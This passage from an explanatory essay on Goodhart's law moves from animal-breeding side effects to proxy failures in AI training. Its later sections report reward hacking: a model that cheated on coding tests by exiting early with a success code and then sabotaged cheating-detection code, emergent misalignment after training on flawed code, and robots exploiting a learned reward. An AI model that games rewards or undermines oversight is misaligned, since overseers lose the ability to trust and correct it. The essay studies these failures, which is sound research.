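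If breeders select on trait 1, trait 2 changes too. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for this *correlated response* in one generation:

CR₂ = i · h₁ · h₂ · r_g · σ₂

Here i is the selection intensity, meaning how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above average on trait 1, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2.

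Suppose breeders choose the top 10 percent of cows and bulls for milk yield, a selection intensity of about 1.75. Milk yield has a heritability of 0.30, fertility has a heritability of 0.04, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.3. The parents' genetic values for milk are then 1.75 × √0.30, or about 0.96 genetic standard deviations, above average. Multiplying by the correlation gives genetic values for fertility about 0.29 genetic standard deviations below average. Genes account for little of the variation in fertility, so this is only about 0.06 standard deviations of fertility itself.

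A farmer would hardly notice such a change. But if the heritabilities, the spread and the correlation stay the same for twenty generations, fertility falls by about 1.15 standard deviations while milk yield rises by more than ten. The average cow is then less fertile than seven out of eight cows were at the start.

Farm records can hide the problem completely. The correlation that a farmer sees between two traits combines genetic and environmental causes:

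r_P = h₁ · h₂ · r_g + e₁ · e₂ · r_E

where e² = 1 − h² for each trait and r_E is the correlation between the environmental effects. In the example, the genetic part is only −0.03. If good feeding helps both traits slightly, so that r_E is 0.1, the environmental part is +0.08. Cows that give more milk are then slightly *more* fertile than others, yet choosing them as parents lowers fertility, because their calves inherit the genes but not the feeding.

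Estimates of genetic correlations are imprecise. In the studies Rauw and colleagues collected, the correlation between milk yield and the number of days from calving to the next pregnancy ranges from 0.15 to 0.68, where a positive correlation is unfavourable. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a weaker correlation of −0.18 between protein yield and a fertility measure with a heritability of 0.04. With that correlation, the loss over twenty generations in the example would be about 0.7 standard deviations.

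### Chickens, turkeys and pigs

Some of the most striking side effects are in broilers, chickens raised for meat. For decades, broilers reached a given weight about a day earlier each year, mostly because of genetic change. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a commercial strain from 1991 with an unselected strain from 1957. By 42 days of age, 9.7 percent of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2 percent of the others. A cartilage disorder of the shinbone affected 47.5 percent of the commercial birds and 1.2 percent of the others. The two strains came from different populations, however, so some of the difference may predate the selection.

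After the third week, most of the deaths in the commercial strain involved sudden collapse, leg problems or ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen). Ascites used to be a disease of high altitudes, where oxygen is scarce, but since about 1980 broilers have developed it even at sea level. A likely reason is that fast growth needs more oxygen, while the birds' hearts and lungs have become smaller relative to their bodies.

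Selection for growth also weakened some defenses against disease but not others. A bacterial outbreak killed 11.8 percent of turkeys from a heavy line and 1.6 percent of unselected turkeys. Fast-growing broilers produced fewer antibodies than unselected ones, but their macrophages and natural killer cells, which can attack infections without prior exposure, worked about as well.

The damage also depended on which production trait breeders chose. In one experiment, 28 percent of male chickens from a line selected for body weight had severe shinbone lesions, compared with 3 percent from a line selected for using less feed per unit of growth. In pigs, by contrast, selection for efficient use of feed reduced litter size, while selection for lean growth had no significant effect on reproduction.

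Some pig traits held steady or probably improved. One experiment bred one line of pigs for faster growth and another for slower growth, until the accumulated selection separating them reached about five standard deviations. It found no significant effect on front-leg soundness. Two studies found a genetic correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between growth rate and birth weight, and heavier piglets are more likely to survive. But in another experiment, 41.5 percent of boars bred for lean growth had weak hind legs, compared with 28.1 percent of unselected boars.

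Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. This would have stopped breeders from making them much heavier, but artificial insemination removed that natural limit on harm and allowed the selection to continue.

### Milk and fertility

The best-controlled evidence on fertility comes from the University of Minnesota, which has kept one line of Holstein cows unselected since 1964 and selected another for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) compares these lines with the national herd. Between 1964 and 2004, the annual yield of American Holsteins rose by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, and cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Both trends appeared in the selected Minnesota line but not in the unselected line, which was managed the same way. Changes in management therefore cannot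 be the main cause of the decline in fertility.

Older experiments, which Rauw and colleagues reviewed, agree less well with one another.

| Breed and length of experiment | Cows compared | Milk, selected and unselected cows | Fertility, selected and unselected cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein, 16 years | 625 | 9,100 and 6,883 kg | No significant difference in the trend of days to pregnancy |
| Jersey, 17 years | 1,056 | 6,594 and 5,528 kg | 110 and 99 days to pregnancy |
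| Holstein, 19 years | 187 | 5,454 and 4,944 kg (in 26 weeks) | 1.9 and 1.8 inseminations, not a significant difference |
| Holstein, 20 years | 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 kg | 217 and 74 days to pregnancy |

The most dramatic result comes from just 20 cows, so its size is uncertain. The largest experiment found a delay of only 11 days.

Some other unselected traits worsened, while others improved. The genetic studies in the review generally link higher yield to more udder infections, leg problems and ketosis, a metabolic disease, but also to fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs. A 23-year experiment with 311 cows found no significant effect on difficult births, retained placentas or udder swelling.

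### After fertility joined the list

In 2003, USDA added fertility to *net merit*, its index of the lifetime profit that farmers can expect from an animal's genes. It measured fertility by *daughter pregnancy rate*, the percentage of a bull's nonpregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period. Fertility's weight in the index was 7 percent at first and 11 percent by 2010. The Dutch education site Groen Kennisnet calls the wider shift towards fertility "corrective breeding".

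Around 2010, breeders also adopted genomic selection, which predicts an animal's genetic value from its DNA. García-Ruiz and Cole (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that genetic trends in fertility, lifespan and udder health then went from near zero to strongly favourable. Breeders still selected strongly for profit, and net merit rose by an average of $85 a year after 2010, compared with $40 a year in the five years before, according to Wiggans and Carrillo (2022) in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*. Fertility recovered under stronger selection than before because breeders were now selecting for it too.

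Breeders can protect a trait while giving up little progress in another if they can measure the protected trait well. Suppose the genetic correlation between milk and fertility is −0.3, as before, and breeders want to keep fertility level. If they knew every animal's genetic values exactly, they would lose less than 5 percent of their progress in milk. If they had only one record of each trait per animal, and the two records were uncorrelated, they would lose about 30 percent, because a single fertility record contains so little genetic information.

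Genetics accounts for only part of the recovery. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that the observed pregnancy rate has risen more since 2000 than its genetic component. It attributes part of the rise to better management, such as programmes that let farmers inseminate cows at a planned time. But it also reports a study of herds whose cows were all managed in the same way. Among cows that had calved once, those whose genes put them in the top quarter for daughter pregnancy rate became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

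USDA later reduced the weight of daughter pregnancy rate to 5 percent in 2021 and 3 percent in 2025. *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025), from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), shows recent trends by comparing cows born in 2020 with cows born in 2015. The table converts these changes to rates per decade and compares them with USDA's forecast for selection on the 2025 index, from a report last revised in February 2026.

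| Average genetic value of Holsteins | Recent change, per decade | Forecast change, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Milk per lactation | +3,000 pounds | +1,500 pounds |
| Productive life | +9.2 months | +7.7 months |
| Heifers conceiving per insemination | +3.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Cows conceiving per insemination | +1.8 points | +2.2 points |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | −0.8 points | −0.2 points |

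Daughter pregnancy rate is falling again, even though it has a positive weight in the selection index. USDA equates a one-point drop with four more days for a cow to become pregnant, so the recent decline adds about three days per decade. Between 1964 and 2004, the increase was seven or eight days per decade.

A specified trait can still decline if its weight is too small to offset its genetic links with more valuable traits. USDA has a separate index for grazing herds, whose cows must calve in the right season. A point of daughter pregnancy rate is worth $17.30 in that index, compared with $6 in net merit, and USDA expects selection on the grazing index to raise the rate slightly.

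It is also unclear whether fertility itself is declining, since heifers and cows have become more likely to conceive at each insemination. Daughter pregnancy rate depends partly on how long farmers wait after calving before they inseminate a cow, and USDA notes that some of the differences may now reflect management decisions. The fertility measures on the list are proxies too. The list now has 12 traits and five composite scores, but USDA still gives animal welfare no monetary value of its own.

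### Counting eggs by the hen or by the cage

The geneticist William Muir protected an unstated goal without adding a trait to the selection criteria. A hen that pecks her cage-mates can lay plenty of eggs while the others are injured or die, so choosing hens by their own egg counts may favour aggression. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites evidence that selection for egg production has made hens more aggressive, although in another study selection for juvenile weight made poultry less aggressive.

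Muir kept hens from the same family together in a cage and selected or rejected them as a group, so a family whose members injured one another scored poorly. In results published in 1996, annual deaths fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 9 percent in the third, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year over the experiment. Muir's unselected hens lived one to a cage, so comparing the selected hens with them can't show how much of the improvement came from better conditions in the group cages.

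A direct comparison of strains in 12-hen cages gives stronger evidence. By 58 weeks of age, about 20 percent of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54 percent of unselected hens and 89 percent of a commercial strain selected mainly on individual performance. These hens had intact beaks. Egg producers often trim beaks to limit injuries, so ordinary farms would have lost fewer hens.

### Are the variants that help both traits used up first?

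The genetic correlation can change during selection. Suppose 100 equally common gene variants each raise milk yield by the same amount. Sixty of them also raise fertility, and the other forty lower it by the same amount. The genetic correlation is then (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2.

Now suppose that selection spreads 50 of the helpful variants to every animal, along with 10 of those that lower fertility. These variants no longer create differences between animals, so only the other 40 affect the correlation, which is now (10 − 30)/40, or −0.5. Fertility has improved up to this point, and a breeder who relied on the original correlation would expect it to keep improving, but further selection for milk will mostly spread the variants that reduce it.

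The change requires some selection on fertility as well as on milk. If selection acts only on milk, all 100 variants have the same advantage, and the ones that also help fertility don't spread any faster than the rest. Natural selection can favour fertility even if breeders ignore it, because infertile cows leave few calves, but it doesn't do the same for the flavour of commercial tomatoes. So this mechanism gives no reason to expect yield and flavour to become negatively correlated while breeders ignore flavour, although selection by earlier growers who cared about taste could have made them so.

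Some evidence from dairy cows fits the theory. Rauw and colleagues cite a review that found little or no association between milk yield and fertility in data from before 1970, but more frequent reports of a negative association after 1975. But these correlations come from farm records, so changes in management could also explain the shift.

The gene *DGAT1* shows how a trade-off can keep a variant from taking over or disappearing. One version raises fat yield but lowers milk and protein yields. Ma and colleagues found that it made up 7 percent of the copies of the gene in the unselected cattle and 29 percent after about twenty years of selection. Its share has changed relatively little since, apparently because selection for fat favours it while selection for milk and protein works against it.

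Other findings from the same study count against the theory. Forty years of selection altered about 40 percent of the Holstein genome, but Ma and colleagues found no variant that selection had made universal. A variant can contribute much less variance well before it becomes universal, since one that spreads from 50 to 90 percent of gene copies contributes only about a third as much as before. But the five largest changes they list were in variants that made up 8 percent or less of gene copies in the unselected cattle and now make up 56 to 61 percent, so these variants contribute more variance than they used to.

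Across the whole genome, genetic markers' effects on milk and on pregnancy rate have a correlation of −0.27. The correlation is the same in the regions that selection changed most. If selection had used up the variants that help both traits, one would expect a stronger trade-off in those regions.

Ma and colleagues favour a different explanation for part of the decline, in which harmful fertility variants spread because they lie near variants that raise milk yield. In support, they found a correlation of −0.30 in selected regions with known fertility genes, compared with −0.21 in those without. If they are right, breeders can avoid some of the damage, because neighbouring variants can separate over the generations, unlike two effects of a single variant.

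### Limited resources

Beilharz and colleagues proposed in 1993 that trade-offs arise because animals have limited resources. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* explains their argument that better feeding can improve an animal's fitness until resources run short again. After that, any further improvement takes resources from something else, such as resistance to disease. This is a biological version of the shared budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

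Dairy cows provide some evidence for this. In early lactation, high-yielding cows usually use more energy than they eat and draw on body reserves. In one study that Rauw and colleagues cite, cows that gave more than 12,000 kilograms of milk lost 0.64 points on a five-point scale of body fat, while those that gave less than 6,000 lost 0.38. Another study found that cows first ovulated about 10 days after their energy deficit peaked, so a longer deficit could delay pregnancy. In poultry, *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis in which selection for faster growth greatly harmed immune function.

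But some side effects come from eating too much. Researchers could force-feed newly hatched chicks from a low-weight line 150 percent more than they chose to eat, but they could not overfeed chicks from a high-weight line, which seem to eat until their guts are full. The high-weight birds also became fatter. Roberts describes something similar in mice in *Side effects of selection in laboratory animals*. Selection for early growth increases appetite, which may not fall enough when growth slows, so the older mice become fat.

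Recent Holsteins are also hard to reconcile with a fixed budget. CDCB's figures show genetic gains in milk, lifespan and conception at the same time, while the cows eat less than expected for their size and yield. A supporter of the theory could plausibly reply that greater efficiency frees resources for other uses, but then people can use the theory to predict a decline only if they know in advance which resource will run short.

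### The tame foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began selecting foxes from fur farms for tameness, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut later took over the experiment. The foxes became friendly towards people, and some had white patches, curly tails or floppy ears. Many accounts present these physical changes as side effects of selection on behaviour alone.

Trut's figures, published in 1999, show that the changes varied greatly in size. A white patch on the head appeared in 12.4 percent of the tame foxes, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary farm foxes. Curly tails rose from 0.8 to 9.4 percent. Floppy ears, perhaps the best known of these traits, rose only from 0.17 to 0.23 percent.

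Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed the usual account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had been selecting foxes since the late 1800s, and showed that some of the supposed side effects existed before Belyaev began. Defenders of the experiment replied that selection for tameness could still have made these traits more common. However, Belyaev started with only about 130 foxes, and traits can also spread by chance in a small breeding population, so an increase in their frequency doesn't by itself show that selection for tameness caused it.

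### What breeding records cannot measure

Breeding records mostly describe how averages change over generations. They show little about tail dependence, because measuring it would require knowing how fertile the highest-yielding cows are within a single population. The formula for the correlated response doesn't help, because it relates the two traits only through their genetic correlation, which can be the same with or without tail dependence. In the example with milk and fertility, twenty generations of selection raise the average yield by more than ten standard deviations, but breeders never select more strictly than the top 10 percent of the current generation.

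The records also don't show what share of unselected traits get worse. Rauw and colleagues set out to collect examples of undesirable effects, and *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) also concentrates on harm. Problems such as lameness in chickens attract more research than traits that stayed the same, and a study that finds no change may never be published. Studies can also miss harm, and Rauw and colleagues warn that many dairy studies were too small to detect real effects. To estimate the share fairly, researchers would have to choose a broad set of traits before selection began and report what happened to all of them.

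## When the optimiser creates new options instead of choosing among existing ones

A copula describes how two qualities vary together in a fixed population. Breeding can move beyond that population, because many generations of selection can raise milk yield so far that nobody could have learned from the first herd how fertile the later cows would be. Engineering, planning and AI training can move beyond the original options much faster. They can produce options that nobody has observed and change how the score relates to the goal.

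### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that break the link between a proxy and a goal. The last column of the table follows from their definitions.

| Mechanism | What breaks the link | Example | Would data on existing options reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | Any noisy measurement | Yes, with enough data |
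| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions unlike those people have observed | Wind speed changes with height in a different way above the lowest layer of the atmosphere | Only if the data reach those conditions |
| Causal | The optimiser's own action changes the link | Windmills alter the wind that made a site attractive | No |
| Adversarial | Other agents react to the score for their own ends | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones | Only if those agents are already reacting |

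The theorems about independent errors concern the regressional mechanism, which affects every inexact measure. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a companion post, calls the adversarial mechanism "arguably more important", partly because it covers AI systems that interact. But the extremal and causal mechanisms are enough to explain why a fixed pool of options can be misleading.

Extremal failures often happen because a simple rule fits ordinary cases well. Suppose a tomato plant's health is x − x²/20, where x is the litres of water it gets each week, and every plant in a garden gets between 0 and 2 litres. In this range, more water always means a healthier plant, so the upper tail dependence between water and health is 1, and choosing the plant with the most water gives the healthiest one. But health peaks at 10 litres, returns to zero at 20 and reaches −40 at 40, so a gardener who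 scores plants by water and can give them any amount will kill them by overwatering.

AI systems make similar mistakes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the example of a vision model that has learned to associate insects with foliage and so fails to recognise them on unusual backgrounds.

A proxy is safe if it stays close to the goal for every option the optimiser could produce. Suppose an option's proxy score and goal value never differ by more than ε. The highest-scoring option then has a goal value within 2ε of the best option's, because its score can be at most ε too high and the best option's score at most ε too low. There is no such guarantee if the proxy is this close only for existing options.

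Causal failures can happen even within the familiar range. Suppose exam results are the sum of teaching quality and exam technique, which are independent and normally distributed with equal spreads. Suppose also that pupils' curiosity rises one for one with teaching quality. The same improvement in results can then have very different effects on curiosity, depending on how much of it comes from better teaching.

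| How someone gets results 4 points above average | Curiosity, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Picks a school that already has them | 2 points higher |
| Improves the teaching at an average school | 4 points higher |
| Adds coaching in exam technique | No change |
| Replaces lessons with coaching, losing 1 point of teaching for every 2 points of technique | 4 points lower |

The joint distribution of results and curiosity predicts the first row correctly and the other three incorrectly. In the last row, technique rises by 8 points and teaching falls by 4. Data on existing schools doesn't show which of the four responses a head teacher will choose when told to raise results.

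Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that acting on a shared cause can help at first and still weaken the proxy. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils may do better on two tests. But the remaining differences between pupils have other causes, so each test becomes a poorer guide to the other. A teacher who changes the grades raises the measure without affecting learning.

### Is independence plausible in a new domain?

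*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats optimisation as picking options with high scores and assumes that the error is independent of the goal. A reviewer objects that independence is implausible because a proxy that works well in the domain that led people to choose it may be unrelated to the goal, or even negatively correlated with it, in other domains. For example, a capable expert can normally judge a research proposal well, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect the effect of such manipulation to behave like random noise.

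The post acknowledges that real optimisation isn't simply selection, and that independence fails in practice because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. But some very good plans are easier to evaluate, such as formal proofs that a computer can check.

In the comments, one of the authors answered a similar complaint from another reader. The author distinguished features that raise a plan's rating by making the plan better from features, such as an optimistic tone, that raise it for no good reason, and thought it reasonable for a toy model to treat the two as independent. For instance, a plan that tricks the judge into typing a huge number into the rating box need not be especially good or bad. In a separate exchange, an author called the extremal mechanism more important overall, but noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, among others, had already formalised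 it.

The defence works for tricks that affect only the rating, but not for manipulative proposals that are also harmful. An optimiser that can change its output may produce far more of these than selection would find. Suppose one proposal in a million is manipulative, harmful and certain to get the top rating. Someone who picks the best of 1,000 proposals will pick one of these about once in a thousand tries. Training could make nearly every proposal one of this kind, at a KL divergence of about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

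If the original system could never write such a proposal, the divergence would be infinite and no number of draws would produce one. But a language model normally gives every text some probability, however tiny, so for these systems finding an option and creating one differ only in degree.

### A recommender that changes its user

The recommender that El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated shows how a causal failure develops. Each suggestion is a number, and the user's original preference is 0.2. After t suggestions, the user's taste is

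(α · 0.2 + the sum of the suggestions so far) / (α + t).

A larger α means a more stable taste. The algorithm first suggests 0. Each time, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves its next suggestion by ω/t in that direction. The designers, who choose ω, assume that α is 50, but it is 5, so the suggestions change the user's taste much more than the designers expect.

Estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest estimate (ω = 0.19) reached a true satisfaction of only 986. The highest true satisfaction was 56,539, at ω = 0.31.

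The sequence of suggestions shows why. With ω at 0.19, the suggestions start at 0, jump to 0.19 and drop to about 0.10. For the user the designers imagine, taste barely changes and the suggestions settle close to 0.2. The real user's taste drifts down to about 0.16, and the suggestions follow it. The algorithm then satisfies a taste it created, about 0.04 below the user's original preference. With ω at 0.31, the early suggestions are high enough to bring the real user's taste back to 0.2.

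The satisfaction formula penalises this miss heavily. A perfect match scores 100,000, but a miss of 0.04 scores only about 600. (The printed formula compares suggestions with the user's current taste, but the reported figures fit a comparison with the original preference, averaged over the 100 rounds.) With a milder penalty, the scores of 986 and 56,539 would be much closer together.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the example to criticise testing algorithms on fixed data, because a deployed algorithm changes the people who produce the next data. Each value of ω therefore needs to be tested separately on users who have been exposed to it. More historical data would not help, because it comes from users whose tastes had not yet responded to the new algorithm. Researchers call this effect *performativity*, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that it grows with a system's power to change its surroundings.

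### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

With robots, researchers can measure an unstated requirement separately from the reward. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with Robometer, a reward model that estimates from images of an attempt whether it succeeded. The simulator recorded what the robot actually did.

In one task, the robot had to open the middle of three drawers. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts, and in 14.1 percent it failed but opened the upper drawer further. Training with Robometer's learned reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and these wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training that rewarded real completion raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures. The learned reward therefore caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures, which could not be detected from the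 success rate alone.

Robometer also looked accurate overall, because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. It scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by noting that training under a KL penalty reweights each attempt by e^(reward/β). Under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above that of the attempts it competes with. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common, while other failures became less common.

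The averages imply that other failures scored about 0.18. A rough calculation that gives every attempt the average reward for its type, with a β of 0.5, predicts 30 percent successes, 23 percent wrong-drawer failures and 47 percent other failures. Training ended close to this, at about 27, 25 and 48 percent. The value of β was chosen to fit, but this single number accounts for all three changes.

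Stronger pressure can also reduce success. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer the robot. One of the two training methods concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, and wrong-drawer failures replaced successes.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0 percent after training on real completion.

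In a second task, the same reward model, Robometer, made violations of an unstated requirement much more common in one arrangement and eliminated them in two others. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. It chose cubes mainly by position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. When the two cubes swapped places, wrong-cube stacks fell from 18 percent to zero and success rose to 88 percent. Wrong-cube stacks also fell to zero in a third set-up, where training used two different decoys.

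Luo and colleagues predicted all three results before training. Their check needs 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained robot, while a single training run takes 5,040. It was right in all nine studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. They also found a remedy for simulated training. They return every object the instruction doesn't name to its original place, render the images again and score those. The wrong drawer then looks untouched, so opening it earns no reward. With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures.

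### Code that passes tests but fails review

Software has a similar gap between what is easy to score and what people want. Automated tests check whether a program works, but a project's maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break other things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who had written each change.

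The maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. After METR adjusted for this, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score. The models had only one attempt, and METR expects that better prompting and feedback could fix many of the problems.

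Merge rates rose along with test scores, but apparently by about 10 points less per year. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a large margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. Part of the rise in merge rates would also occur even if the quality of the passing code stayed the same, because models passed more tests and METR assumed maintainers would reject every change that failed them.

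Quality doesn't follow test scores in any fixed way across the individual models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more passing changes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Companies have since begun to score the missing part. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition in which maintainers wrote the standards for their own projects. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is correct, but later changing where the function sends its warnings would split the message in two. The maintainers'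 standard rejects this. In June 2026 the model scored 51.8 percent on the full set of tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest third.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria. Mergeability is now a specified goal for anyone who trains or chooses models by this benchmark, much as fertility became one for dairy breeders. The new score is a proxy too, and language models do part of the grading. The task writers looked for weaknesses by trying to pass the tasks with deliberately bad solutions.

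### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on one task can also change how a model behaves on seemingly unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues review evidence that models that learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive people and undermine oversight.

Anthropic published an example in November 2025. Its researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, before any test could fail. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated tests of honesty and cooperation. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

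After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to see itself as a bad actor when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission. They deliberately chose tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does in normal training.

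Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had found something similar in early 2025 without using any reward in training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class.

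Good behaviour can also spread. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in models that narrow training had damaged. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, almost all of them in English. It also became better at following instructions in other languages, although its scores on some reading and translation tests fell. Restoring a damaged model is weaker evidence for optimism than improving an ordinary one, because the good behaviour was there before the damage.

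### What a fixed pool can predict

| Change | Unstated quality | Outcome | Could the original options have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot learns to open a drawer | Leaving the wrong drawer alone | Driven down | Yes |
| Robot learns to stack, with the decoy in the favoured position | Choosing the right cube | Driven down | Yes |
| Robot learns to stack, in the other two set-ups | Choosing the right cube | Improves along | Yes |
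| Newer models pass more software tests | Code that maintainers would merge | Improves along, but more slowly | Not tested |
| Model learns to cheat on programming tasks | Honesty and cooperation elsewhere | Driven down | Probably not |
| Spoiled model trains on harmless examples | Good behaviour elsewhere | Improves along | Not tested |

None of these experiments clearly shows a return to the original average. The recommender might be an example, but only if 986 is close to the average across all 100,000 settings. Training changes the system that produces every output, so it is less likely than selection to leave an unstated quality unchanged. But six results are far too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, especially since researchers tend to publish the surprising ones.

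The robot studies are the best evidence that a fixed pool can predict what training will do. Luo and colleagues caution that training "also creates new behavior", so their formula is only a first approximation. The formula worked because the untrained robot already opened the wrong drawer or stacked the wrong cube in 14 to 20 percent of attempts. A behaviour that never appears in 512 attempts could still occur in about 0.6 percent of attempts, and training could make it common if it scores well. A behaviour the untrained robot cannot produce will not appear however many attempts are sampled.

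In Anthropic's study, the remedy of giving the model permission to cheat greatly changed its behaviour elsewhere, even though it cheated on the same tasks and earned much the same rewards either way. Data on how rewards and honesty go together in the original model's answers could hardly have predicted this, because the difference came from what the model learned by cheating. Developers can find such effects only by training a model and then testing qualities that the reward doesn't measure.
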